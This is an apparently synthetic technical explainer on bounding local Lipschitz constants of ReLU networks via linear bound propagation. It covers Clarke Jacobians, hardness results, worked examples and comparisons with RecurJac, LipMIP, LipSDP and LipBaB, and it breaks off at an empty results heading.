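# Computing local Lipschitz constants of neural networks by bound propagation

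## What a local Lipschitz constant is and why it is hard to compute

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, the output never moves more than three times as far as the input did. A neural network turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image) into another (such as a score for each possible label), and a small constant means that small changes to the image cannot change the scores by much. Researchers therefore use the constant to study robustness against deliberately altered inputs, as well as fairness and generalization. A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only inputs in one small region. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed how to compute guaranteed upper bounds on it for networks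 far too large for exact methods. Their method applies an existing technique for bounding a network's outputs to the network's derivatives.

### The definition, and what it certifies

Write f for the network and X for an open region of inputs. The local Lipschitz constant of f over X is

L(f, X) = sup ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all pairs of distinct points x, x′ in X,

where "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. The global constant is the same expression with X equal to the whole input space. It can never be smaller than a local constant, and it is often much larger, because it has to hold for every pair of inputs, however far they lie from the point of interest.

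The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of length, and the choice matters. Shi and colleagues use the l-infinity norm on both input and output: the length of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value. Their region is a box of radius ε around a point x₀, which holds every input whose entries each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. (The box includes its boundary and X in the definition does not, but a network is continuous, so the constant is the same either way.)

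The Jacobian of f at a point is the matrix of its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. If every input entry may move by up to ε, an output increases most when each entry moves by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. The increase is then ε times the sum of the absolute values in that output's row. So with these norms, the local constant is the largest row sum of absolute Jacobian entries anywhere in the region.

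A network small enough to check by hand will be useful throughout:

f(s, t) = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(s − t).

ReLU, the most common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron's pre-activation is the value that enters its ReLU, here s + t or s − t. Where both pre-activations are positive, f equals 2s, so its Jacobian is (2, 0). The Jacobian is (1, 1) where only the first is positive, (1, −1) where only the second is, and (0, 0) where neither is. The absolute values of the entries sum to 2, 2, 2 and 0 respectively in the four cases, so the global constant is 2. On the box of radius 1 around (−3, 0), however, both pre-activations are negative, so f does not change and the local constant is 0.

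A bound on the constant turns directly into a proof about classification. Suppose the network gives label c the highest score at x₀, and let m be the score of c minus the score of some rival label. If m has local constant M over the box, then every x in the box satisfies

m(x) ≥ m(x₀) − M‖x − x₀‖ ≥ m(x₀) − Mε,

so c beats the rival everywhere in the box as soon as m(x₀) > Mε. With a margin of 0.5 at the point, a constant of 4 and a radius of 0.1, the condition reads 0.5 > 0.4 and the certificate holds. The argument goes through unchanged if M is merely some number no smaller than the true constant. It collapses if M might be too small. That asymmetry is why the field cares so much about sound bounds, upper bounds that never fall below the true value, and why a sampled estimate, however close, proves nothing. It also pays to bound the constant of the difference m directly: if all one knows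 is that each score moves by at most Lε, the margin could shrink by 2Lε.

### Kinks and the Clarke Jacobian

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and a ReLU network has such kinks throughout its input space. A formula that takes the largest Jacobian norm in a region must therefore specify how to treat the points where the Jacobian is undefined.

At a kink x, the usual substitute for the Jacobian is the Clarke Jacobian, named after the mathematician Frank Clarke. It is the set of all limits of Jacobians along sequences of points that converge to x and at which f is differentiable, together with all weighted averages of those limits (their convex hull). For ReLU at zero, it is the interval [0, 1]. For the small network above, at the origin, it is the convex hull of (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0). Where f is continuously differentiable, it contains only the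 ordinary Jacobian.

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that this is the right substitute. For any Lipschitz continuous function and any choice of norms,

L(f, X) = sup ‖J‖, over all J in the Clarke Jacobian of f at points of X.

The local Lipschitz constant is at least the supremum of the Jacobian norm because, near any differentiable point, a small enough step in the worst direction gives a ratio of output change to step length as close as one likes to the Jacobian norm there. It is at most the supremum because f never changes faster than that along the straight segment from x to x′, so the total change is at most the supremum times the distance. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an elementary version of the second argument for piecewise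 linear functions on the whole space, cutting the segment wherever it crosses from one linear piece into the next.

The walk needs the segment to stay inside X. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that the equality requires a convex domain. On a region shaped like the letter C, a function can increase slowly from one tip to the other and still take very different values at the two tips, which lie close together. The Shi et al. method works on a box, which is convex, so it always meets this condition.

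### Where the chain rule goes wrong

Software does not compute Clarke Jacobians from sequences of points. It uses the chain rule, which multiplies the weight matrices of the layers together with the slopes of the ReLUs in between, and at a kink it has to pick some slope. This can go wrong even for a function with no kink at all. Take

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

For positive x the second term vanishes and g(x) = x. For negative x the first term vanishes and g(x) = −(−x) = x. So g is the identity, its derivative is 1 everywhere, and its Clarke Jacobian at 0 is {1}. But the chain rule gives the slope of the first ReLU plus the slope of the second. At x = 0 each slope can be anything in [0, 1], so the sum can be anything in [0, 2].

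The PyTorch library sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it would return 0 for g. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives a PyTorch program that subtracts one ReLU formula for the maximum of four numbers from another. The program always outputs zero, but its computed derivative is nonzero for some inputs. One remedy, from Kakade and Lee's *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018), is to rewrite the library functions so that at a kink they follow the branch the input would enter if it moved slightly in a chosen direction.

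Jordan and Dimakis instead ask which networks have the problem. For each neuron, consider the set of inputs where its pre-activation is exactly zero. They say that a network with d inputs is in *general position* if, for any k of its neurons, these sets intersect only in pieces of dimension d − k. With one input, this means that no two neurons can have their kinks at the same point, so g is not in general position, because both of its neurons switch at 0. The network f(s, t) is in general position, since its two kinks are lines in the plane that cross at a single point. For networks in general position, the set of possible chain-rule answers equals the Clarke Jacobian at every input. The networks that fail the condition have measure zero among all choices of weights, so a small random change to the weights restores it with probability 1.

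The nudge can also change the true answer. Replacing −x in g with 0.01 − x makes both neurons active between 0 and 0.01, so the real slope there is 2. A smaller shift does the same on a shorter interval, so networks arbitrarily close to g have the slope of 2 that the chain rule wrongly gave for g.

An upper bound remains valid even when the network is not in general position. The chain rule can produce the Jacobian of every linear piece of the network that touches x, by giving each ambiguous neuron its slope on that piece. The Clarke Jacobian is the convex hull of these Jacobians, and a norm reaches its maximum over the hull at one of them. So the largest norm over all matrices the chain rule can produce is at least the true constant. Outside general position, this bound may become looser, and an exact method loses its exactness.

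### How hard the problem is

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, so in principle one could list the pieces, compute the Jacobian on each and take the largest norm. This is impractical because the number of pieces can grow like n to the power (ℓ − 1)d for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons in each hidden layer, and d is 784 even for small images of handwritten digits.

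A much faster exact method is unlikely to exist. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard in the Euclidean norm, even for networks with a single hidden layer. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem in a large class that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Froese and colleagues extended the result to all the standard norms, including l-infinity. They also showed that listing the pieces is essentially the best possible strategy under the exponential time hypothesis, the widely held assumption that the logical satisfiability problem 3SAT cannot be solved in less than exponential time.

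Approximating the constant with a guarantee is also hard. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under the same hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it even within a factor that grows almost linearly with the size of the network. Their proof encodes a well-known hard graph problem, finding the largest set of vertices of which no two share an edge. The network has one input and one neuron per vertex. Each neuron switches on only when its own input is close to +1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1, so the neurons of two neighbouring vertices can never be on together. Jordan and Dimakis choose the weights so that, at suitable inputs, each active neuron adds exactly 1 to the norm of the gradient, and the largest gradient norm equals the size of the largest such set. They take the whole space as the region, but the inputs that attain the maximum all lie just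 inside ±1, so the problem is just as hard on a box of radius 1 around the origin.

Froese and colleagues note that with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any factor, however large. To see why, take a network with one hidden layer from a family for which it is NP-hard to decide whether the output is ever positive, and pass its output through one more ReLU. If the output is never positive, the new network is constantly zero and its Lipschitz constant is zero. Otherwise the constant is above zero. An approximation within any factor would have to distinguish these two cases, and so would decide whether the original output is ever positive.

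The Lipschitz constant of a deep network can be hard to compute even when the network has few inputs. A pair of neurons can fold an interval onto itself, and each additional fold doubles the number of linear pieces. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) uses deep networks with a single input to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor of 22/21 unless P = NP. For input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, Froese and colleagues compute the l-infinity constant in time that is exponential only in the number of inputs. But in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) rule out such an algorithm for these networks in the Euclidean norm under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer and on the unit ball.

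These results concern the worst case, and a network trained on photographs may not resemble an encoded graph problem. Jordan and Dimakis compute exact constants for small networks with mixed-integer programming, whose running time is exponential only in the worst case. For larger networks, the realistic aim is a sound bound that is tight in practice, though without a guarantee of tightness.

### The product of layer norms

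The sound bound that is fastest to compute is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. If one function magnifies distances by at most a and the next by at most b, applying both in succession magnifies them by at most ab. The bound follows because a linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the norm of its weight matrix and ReLU's is 1. In the l-infinity case, each norm is again a largest row sum, and the computation takes almost no time.

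For f(s, t), the first layer has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), with norm 2, and the output layer is (1, 1), also with norm 2. The product is 4, twice the true global constant. It is still 4 on the box around (−3, 0), where the true local constant is 0, because the product does not depend on the region. Even globally, the product is too large by a factor of 2 because the output layer's worst case has both hidden neurons rising by the full amount together, which would require t to increase and decrease at the same time.

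Scaman and Virmaux analyse this second loss in the Euclidean norm. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most, after the ReLUs have acted on it, lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. If the directions are random and each matrix has one dominant direction, the product is too large by a factor of about π per activation layer, or roughly a hundredfold for five linear layers. This setting is idealised, and the overshoot can be far larger in real networks. For a six-layer convolutional network on the image collection TinyImageNet, Shi and colleagues report an average product of about 87 million over 100 test images, while their own method proves a bound of 25,096.

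### Linear bound propagation

The technique behind that second figure comes from neural network verification, where the task is to find guaranteed limits on a network's output for a given box of inputs. It is easiest to learn in that setting, before adding derivatives.

Each layer computes pre-activations zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ from the previous layer's values hᵢ₋₁, and every layer except the last then applies ReLU to get hᵢ. Without the ReLUs, the output would be a linear function of the input, and finding its maximum over a box would be trivial. Linear bound propagation replaces each ReLU with a linear relaxation, which is a pair of straight lines that enclose the ReLU between them.

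Consider a neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l and u over the whole box. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) is just z. If u ≤ 0, it is 0. Both are linear already and cost nothing. The interesting case is l < 0 < u, an unstable neuron. The upper line then joins the two end points of the ReLU graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The lower line passes through the origin, ReLU(z) ≥ kz, and its slope k can be any value between 0 and 1. The upper line is furthest from ReLU(z) at z = 0, where the gap is −lu/(u − l), so the bounds are loose when z has a wide range.

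Now take f(s, t) on the box of radius 1 around the origin. Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, and the upper line for each neuron is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

f(s, t) ≤ (s + t)/2 + 1 + (s − t)/2 + 1 = s + 2 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2. Interval bounds enclose each neuron between the constants 0 and 2, so their upper bound on the sum is 4. Unlike these constants, the sloped lines preserve both neurons' dependence on t, so the two t terms cancel in the sum.

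In a deeper network the same substitution runs backward from the output. At every stage one has an inequality of the form

output ≤ Ahᵢ + c

for some row of coefficients A and some constant c. Replace each entry of hᵢ by one of its two lines: the upper line if its coefficient in A is positive, the lower line if it is negative, since a negative coefficient turns a lower limit into an upper one. What remains is linear in zᵢ. Insert zᵢ = Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ, collect terms, and the inequality has the same form one layer further down. After the first layer it reads output ≤ A₀x + c, with x the network's input. Over the box, the largest value of A₀x is A₀x₀ plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of A₀, by the same reasoning that produced the row sum earlier. In the example A₀ is (1, 0), c is 2 and x₀ is the origin, so the limit is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

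Swapping the roles of the lines gives a lower limit on the output. This limit depends on the free slope k. For f(s, t), k = 0 gives the exact lower limit of 0, and k = 1 gives −2. Some verifiers optimise these slopes to tighten the final bound.

All of this requires bounds l and u for every neuron. We compute these intermediate bounds first, layer by layer. The first layer's bounds follow exactly from the box. For the second layer, we treat each pre-activation as if it were the output and run the backward substitution from there, using the lines fixed by the first layer's bounds. We then do the same for each later layer. A network with many layers therefore needs many backward passes, each longer than the one before. Looseness also compounds across layers, because a loose bound in an early layer widens the range computed for later pre-activations, which makes more neurons unstable and widens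 the gap between their upper and lower lines.

Bound propagation can bound quantities other than a network's scores. It works for any computation made of linear steps and nonlinear steps that can be enclosed between two lines. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is such a computation because it is a product of weight matrices and neuron slopes. If the intermediate bounds on a neuron's pre-activation are both positive, its slope is 1, and if they are both negative, its slope is 0.

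## Bounding the Clarke Jacobian step by step

An unstable neuron's slope may be 0 in one part of the region and 1 in another, so the Jacobian is no longer a fixed product of matrices. Shi and colleagues write the Jacobian's computation as a graph and apply linear bound propagation to that graph.

### The backward graph

Write Jᵢ for the derivative of the network's output with respect to hᵢ₋₁, the values that enter layer i. The last of the n layers is linear, so Jₙ = Wₙ. For the earlier layers, the chain rule gives

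Jᵢ = Jᵢ₊₁ Dᵢ Wᵢ,

where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of layer i's ReLUs. J₁ is the Jacobian of the whole network. Shi and colleagues append these steps to the network's computation graph, much as training software does when it prepares to compute gradients, and finish with the norm of J₁. The appended part is the backward graph. It depends on the original network only through the pre-activations, which determine the slopes in Dᵢ.

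For the network f(s, t) = ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(s − t), J₂ is (1, 1). If the two neurons have slopes d₁ and d₂, one more step gives

J₁ = (d₁ + d₂, d₁ − d₂),

and setting each slope to 0 or 1 recovers the four Jacobians of the previous section.

Multiplication by a weight matrix is linear, so the only steps on the backward graph that need a relaxation are the absolute values inside the norm and the product of Jᵢ₊₁ with Dᵢ when both can vary. Both relaxations need intermediate bounds. Once forward bound propagation has fixed the slopes of the stable neurons, the method bounds the entries of Jₙ₋₁, Jₙ₋₂, and so on down to J₁, and then bounds the norm. If the network has several outputs, the method bounds each row sum separately and keeps the largest bound, so it is enough to explain the calculation for one row.

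The substitution ends at Jₙ, which is the known matrix Wₙ, and the result is a number. A verifier would still have to maximise a linear function over the box at this point, but here the box was needed only to determine which neurons are unstable. The slope of an unstable neuron may then be anything in [0, 1], regardless of x and of every other neuron's slope. The bound stays sound because the allowed combinations of slopes include all those that occur, though they may also include some that never do.

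The exact maximum is still hard to find after the slopes are freed. Even with one hidden layer, finding the largest sum of absolute gradient entries is equivalent to Max-Cut, the hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, cite this result of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang as a reason to compute bounds instead.

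### Relaxing the norm

Suppose an entry J of J₁ lies between L and U. The graph of |J| is V-shaped, so the straight line that joins its two end points (the chord) never falls below it:

|J| ≤ |L| + (|U| − |L|)(J − L)/(U − L).

This is Proposition 1 of the paper, applied to each entry and summed. If L and U have the same sign, the chord coincides with |J|, so the relaxation is exact. There is no lower line because the goal is only to bound the norm from above.

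A simpler choice would be the constant max(|L|, |U|), but it doesn't account for the fact that one entry may have to shrink for another to grow. Suppose that the first neuron of f(s, t) is known to be on. Then J₁ = (1 + d₂, 1 − d₂), with entries in [1, 2] and [0, 1]. The constants add up to 3, while the chords add up to the true value, (1 + d₂) + (1 − d₂) = 2.

When both neurons are unstable, the chord gives a looser bound. The second entry then ranges from −1 to 1, so its chord is flat at height 1, and the bound becomes d₁ + d₂ + 1 ≤ 3, whereas the true constant is 2.

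### Relaxing the product of J and D

Now take one entry J of Jᵢ₊₁, with range [L, U], and the slope D of the neuron it belongs to. If the neuron is stable, JD is either 0 or J, and both are linear. If the neuron is unstable, JD can be anything between 0 and J, so its exact limits are

min(J, 0) ≤ JD ≤ max(J, 0).

This is Proposition 2. When J cannot change sign, these limits are again linear: they are 0 and J, in one order or the other. The remaining case is L < 0 < U, where both limits bend at zero. The upper limit is ReLU(J) and the lower one is −ReLU(−J), which means that the chord already used for ReLU networks works here too. Proposition 3 gives the two lines:

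−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ JD ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

For J in [−1, 1], the linear bounds are (J − 1)/2 and (J + 1)/2. They are 1 apart, whereas the interval bounds −1 and 1 are 2 apart.

As in an ordinary network, the sign of a product's coefficient determines which of the two lines replaces the product. The result is linear in the entries of Jᵢ₊₁, so the next step can begin.

These lines are the best possible, by Theorem 4. Any other valid upper line lies strictly above this one at every J strictly between L and U, and any other valid lower line lies strictly below. A valid upper line must be at least 0 at J = L, where D might be 0, and at least U at J = U, where D might be 1. The chord equals these minimum values at both endpoints, so any other valid line is higher everywhere in between. The proof for the lower line is symmetric. Because each best line is unique, the backward graph has no counterpart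 to the free slope k of the forward graph.

However, the theorem covers only a single neuron, with D free in [0, 1] whatever the value of J, and lines that depend on J alone. In a network, J, D and the slopes of all the other neurons depend on the same input x. For the identity network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), J₂ = (1, −1) is constant, so the product relaxation is exact. The bound on the network's slope is still 2 instead of 1, because the method treats the two neurons' slopes as independent.

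### A worked example

The advantage of sloped lines over intervals first appears with two hidden layers. For x in [−1, 1], let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.5),

f = ReLU(h₁ − h₂ + 0.25) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁ − 0.25).

The two outer pre-activations are negatives of each other, so f is the absolute value of h₁ − h₂ + 0.25. It equals 0.25 up to x = −0.5, falls to 0 at x = −0.25, rises back to 0.25 at x = 0 and stays there. Its slope is 0, −1 or 1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

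The weight matrices have l-infinity norms 1, 2 and 2, so the layer-norm product is 4.

For the other two bounds, start with the pre-activations. In the first layer they range over [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5]. In the second layer each truly ranges over [−0.25, 0.25], so any sound bounds will include both signs. All four neurons are unstable. Let d₁ and d₂ be the slopes in the first layer, and d₃ and d₄ those in the second. The output layer gives J₃ = (1, 1), and the second layer's weights have rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so

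J₂ = (d₃ − d₄, d₄ − d₃) = (p, −p), with p = d₃ − d₄ in [−1, 1].

Both first-layer weights are 1, which leaves

J₁ = p·d₁ + (−p)·d₂.

Interval bounds place each of the two products in [−1, 1], so J₁ lies in [−2, 2] and the bound is 2. J₁ could equal 2 only if p were 1 in the first product and −1 in the second.

The linear relaxation keeps p in the expression. The upper lines are (p + 1)/2 for the first product and (−p + 1)/2 for the second, and they add up to

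J₁ ≤ (p + 1)/2 + (−p + 1)/2 = 1.

The lower lines add up to −1 in the same way. J₁ therefore lies in [−1, 1], where the chord of the absolute value is constant at 1, so the bound equals the true constant. Each relaxed product still overestimates what p allows, but the two entries of J₂ cancel when the lines are added. Multiplying the coefficients (½, ½) on J₂ by the second layer's weights gives (0, 0), so the uncertainty about d₃ and d₄ does not affect the bound.

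### RecurJac and Fast-Lip

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh had already developed RecurJac, a recursive algorithm that bounds every entry of the Jacobian. They did not describe it as bound propagation, but Shi and colleagues prove that, given the same bounds on the slopes, it is equivalent to a version of their own scheme that uses interval bounds wherever the range of J includes both signs. It would therefore return 2 on the example above. RecurJac uses interval bounds even for a neuron that is always on, where JD equals J and no relaxation is necessary.

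RecurJac itself improved on Fast-Lip, an algorithm for ReLU networks that Weng and colleagues published in 2018. Fast-Lip bounds the Jacobian layer by layer, but according to Zhang and colleagues, it gives useful robustness guarantees only for networks with fewer than four layers. Their improvement starts from the entries of J whose sign is known. For these entries, the sign determines which value of D makes the product largest, so the algorithm fixes D at that value and merges it into the neighbouring weight matrix. This leaves the same kind of problem for a network with one fewer layer, and the algorithm repeats the step.

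For example, suppose two entries of J both equal some unknown q between 1 and 3, both neurons are on, and the next weights are 1 and −1. The resulting entry is q − q = 0, but the two ranges alone show only that it lies between −2 and 2. RecurJac carries the expression back to the weights that produced q, so the two terms cancel. It can't do this when the entries of J can have either sign, and the lines of Proposition 3 help in that case.

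For a network with L layers, the recursion takes at most L times as much computation as Fast-Lip. Zhang and colleagues also tried running the recursion from the input side, which usually gave slightly tighter bounds but could be much slower.

### Other activations and the software

The scheme also works for activation functions with slopes other than 0 and 1. The range of the pre-activation gives a range [a, b] for the slope D, so the product JD lies between min(aJ, bJ) and max(aJ, bJ). Each bound consists of two straight pieces that meet at J = 0, and the chord relaxes it as before. For example, the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25. If its pre-activation lies between −1 and 2, its slope is lowest at 2, the end further from zero, so D lies between about 0.105 and 0.25.

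This treatment discards how the slope varies with the pre-activation. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) designed dedicated relaxations for the derivatives of the sigmoid and of tanh, a similar S-shaped function. They report much tighter bounds than those from building the derivatives out of operations their verifier already supported. Products of two varying quantities remained a serious obstacle because linear functions bound them loosely. Shi and colleagues avoid the generic relaxation of a product for the same reason, since applying it to JD would give bounds about as loose as RecurJac's intervals.

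Their implementation builds on Verified-Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA* (2020), an open-source library for linear bound propagation. A user writes the computation in PyTorch, and the library derives the bounds by traversing its graph, much as PyTorch derives gradients. Because the Jacobian is now a graph too, the method can reuse the library's efficient treatment of convolutional layers. The original RecurJac code had to convert such layers into much larger fully connected ones. The library has included bounds on Jacobians and local Lipschitz constants since November 2022, and these bounds have covered tanh and sigmoid since December 2025.

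### Branch-and-bound

If time allows, the method can tighten its bound by splitting on an unstable neuron. It computes one bound for the inputs that make the neuron's pre-activation negative and another for those that make it positive. The neuron's slope is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so neither case needs a relaxation for that neuron. The two cases cover every input except those exactly at the kink, which cannot raise the maximum because the norm is largest when the neuron's slope is 0 or 1. The larger of the two bounds is therefore a sound bound for the whole region.

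One split, on the first neuron, is enough to lower the bound for f(s, t) from 3 to 2, the exact constant. If the neuron is on, the entries of J₁ are 1 + d₂ and 1 − d₂, and the chords give a bound of 2, as shown above. If it is off, J₁ = (d₂, −d₂). Neither entry can change sign, so the norm is exactly 2d₂, which is at most 2.

The algorithm keeps a pool of cases, each with its own bound. The overall bound is the largest of these, so it can only be lowered by tightening the cases with the largest bounds. Each round, the algorithm takes a batch of those cases, splits one neuron in each, and bounds all the new cases together on a GPU. It continues until time runs out or nothing is left to split. The overall bound is sound after every round, so the algorithm can be stopped early.

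Much depends on the choice of neuron, since k splits in succession can produce 2ᵏ cases. Shi and colleagues estimate how much each split would help by the score

½(U − L)² × (the coefficient that bound propagation has attached to the neuron).

The first factor is the area between the two lines of Proposition 3, which splitting the neuron eliminates. The area between interval bounds would be twice as large. The second factor measures how strongly that looseness affects the final bound. The algorithm splits the neuron with the highest score.

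The area formula fits the case L < 0 < U. When J is constant, L equals U and the published score is zero, even if the neuron's slope is still uncertain. This always happens in the last hidden layer, where J comes directly from the output weights. Both neurons of f(s, t) have a score of zero, although splitting either one lowers the bound from 3 to 2. The score is a heuristic for choosing which neuron to split, and a poor choice slows the computation but leaves the bound sound.

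One might expect the bound to reach the exact constant once every unstable neuron has been split, because each case then has a single, fully known Jacobian. But some of the cases may contain no inputs at all. Consider the identity network g again on an interval around zero. Splitting its two neurons produces four cases:

| First neuron, slope of ReLU(x) | Second neuron, slope of ReLU(−x) | Bound on the slope of g | Inputs |
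|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 1 | x > 0 |
| off | on | 1 | x < 0 |
| off | off | 0 | none |
| on | on | 2 | none |

The last row requires x to be both positive and negative, which is impossible, but it still keeps the overall bound at 2. Loose forward bounds have a similar effect when they classify a neuron as unstable although it never switches on within the box. The bound still includes the "on" case, even though no input in the box produces it.

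As Shi and colleagues describe their procedure, splitting one neuron leaves the pre-activation bounds of the others unchanged, and they mention no test for impossible cases. One of their results fits this explanation. On a four-layer network with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, branch-and-bound stopped after 16 of the 60 seconds allowed, with a bound of 12.36 against an exact value of 12.32. The early stop suggests that nothing was left to split in the worst case, and an impossible combination of slopes would account for the difference.

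A remedy exists in verification: use the condition that defines a case when computing the other bounds. Suppose the first neuron of g is on, so that x ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, the term βx is then non-negative, and adding it to the second neuron's pre-activation gives

−x ≤ −x + βx.

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0, so the second neuron is never on in this case, the slope of g is at most 1, and the impossible row disappears. β is a Lagrange multiplier, and a verifier can search for the value that gives the tightest bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes such multipliers in a later branch-and-bound framework for verifying network outputs. The framework also covers functions other than ReLU, for which zero is not always the best split point, and takes the split points from a precomputed table. For a smooth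 function, a split only narrows the range of slopes, so the same neuron may need splitting again.

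## Comparison with mixed-integer, semidefinite and other methods

LipMIP, the mixed-integer method of Jordan and Dimakis, computed the exact value of 12.32, which showed that a small gap remained after branch-and-bound. LipMIP and the other competing methods keep information that the Shi et al. method discards, but they are slower or measure distance in a different norm.

### LipMIP

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear function under linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. LipMIP gives every unstable neuron a variable a, either 0 or 1, that stands for its slope. If the pre-activation z lies between l and u, the inequalities

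l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua

force z to be non-negative when a = 1 and non-positive when a = 0. The backward pass multiplies a by a derivative J that lies between L and U. Four more inequalities make a new variable p equal to this product:

La ≤ p ≤ Ua and J − U(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ J − L(1 − a).

The first pair gives p = 0 when a = 0, and the second pair gives p = J when a = 1. The forward pass encodes ReLU(z) = az in the same way.

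Because the same a appears in both passes, the program allows only combinations of slopes that some input in the region produces. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 0.01), whose two neurons are never active at the same time, it returns the exact Lipschitz constant, 1. The splitting that Shi and colleagues describe would stop at a bound of 2.

LipMIP computes the Lipschitz constant exactly for networks in general position, in the l-infinity and l1 norms. If the solver is stopped early, it still returns a valid upper bound, because it uses relaxations in which the binary variable a may take any value between 0 and 1. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers, and they value it partly as a benchmark. For example, they used it to find that training a small network with an l2 penalty on the weights gave it a larger Lipschitz constant than training with no penalty.

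### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the global constant in the Euclidean (l2) norm. Their method, LipSDP, compares two inputs directly and never forms a Jacobian. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation changes by Δ between the two inputs and its output changes by δ. ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so δ lies between 0 and Δ, which means that

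δ(Δ − δ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP replaces each activation function with this quadratic constraint. It then looks for the smallest ρ, and a weight λ ≥ 0 for each constraint, such that

‖output change‖² + Σ 2λδ(Δ − δ) ≤ ρ‖input change‖²

for all values of the changes. The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so √ρ is a sound bound. The inequality amounts to saying that a certain matrix, linear in ρ and the λs, has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle.

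A network with two neurons shows the gain over the layer-norm product:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere, so its constant is 1. Each weight matrix has Euclidean norm √2, so the product is 2. Both pre-activations change by the same Δ as the input, and with both λs equal to 1,

(δ₁ − δ₂)² + 2δ₁(Δ − δ₁) + 2δ₂(Δ − δ₂) = Δ² − (Δ − δ₁ − δ₂)² ≤ Δ².

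This proves the exact constant, 1. LipSDP does not use the biases in its calculation, so it cannot account for where in the input space the neurons switch.

Fazlyab and colleagues offer three variants. LipSDP-Layer uses one λ per layer and LipSDP-Neuron one per neuron, which costs more time but gives tighter bounds. LipSDP-Network adds a constraint for every pair of neurons, and they present it as the most accurate. It is not sound. The added constraint is

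(δ₁ − δ₂)((Δ₁ − Δ₂) − (δ₁ − δ₂)) ≥ 0,

and the two-neuron network violates it. There Δ₁ = Δ₂, so the constraint reduces to −(δ₁ − δ₂)² ≥ 0, and the two neurons would always have to change by the same amount. But as x goes from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0. With this false constraint, the program "certifies" constants as close to zero as one likes. The slope condition compares two values of one function, whereas δ₁ and δ₂ are changes along different stretches of the ReLU.

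*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) reports two examples of the problem. For a small network trained on wine-quality data, LipSDP-Network returned 1.30, which is below the exact constant of 1.74, while LipSDP-Neuron returned a valid bound of 1.84. For a network for bike-sharing data, LipSDP-Network returned 5,895, while the exact constant is 10,802.

The remaining variants scale further than LipMIP. LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues bound blocks of a few layers separately and multiply the results. This took about 12 minutes for 500 layers of 100 neurons, but the resulting bound is loose in the same way as the product of layer norms.

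### LipBaB

LipBaB, which Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan published in 2021, is a branch-and-bound method like that of Shi and colleagues. Its bounds are looser, but it tracks the input region of each case more precisely. It bounds the Jacobian by multiplying matrices whose entries are intervals, then takes the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values. If the bound is too loose, it splits on an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are linear within the current case, so the condition that this neuron is on is a linear inequality on the input.

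Each case corresponds to a region of the input space, and LipBaB drops the case if that region is empty. Once a case has no unstable neurons, its Jacobian is a single matrix, whose norm is the exact Lipschitz constant for that region. If the algorithm runs to completion, it returns the true constant in any of the standard norms. However, interval bounds are so loose that it may have to split a great many times before it finishes.

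### Results on small networks

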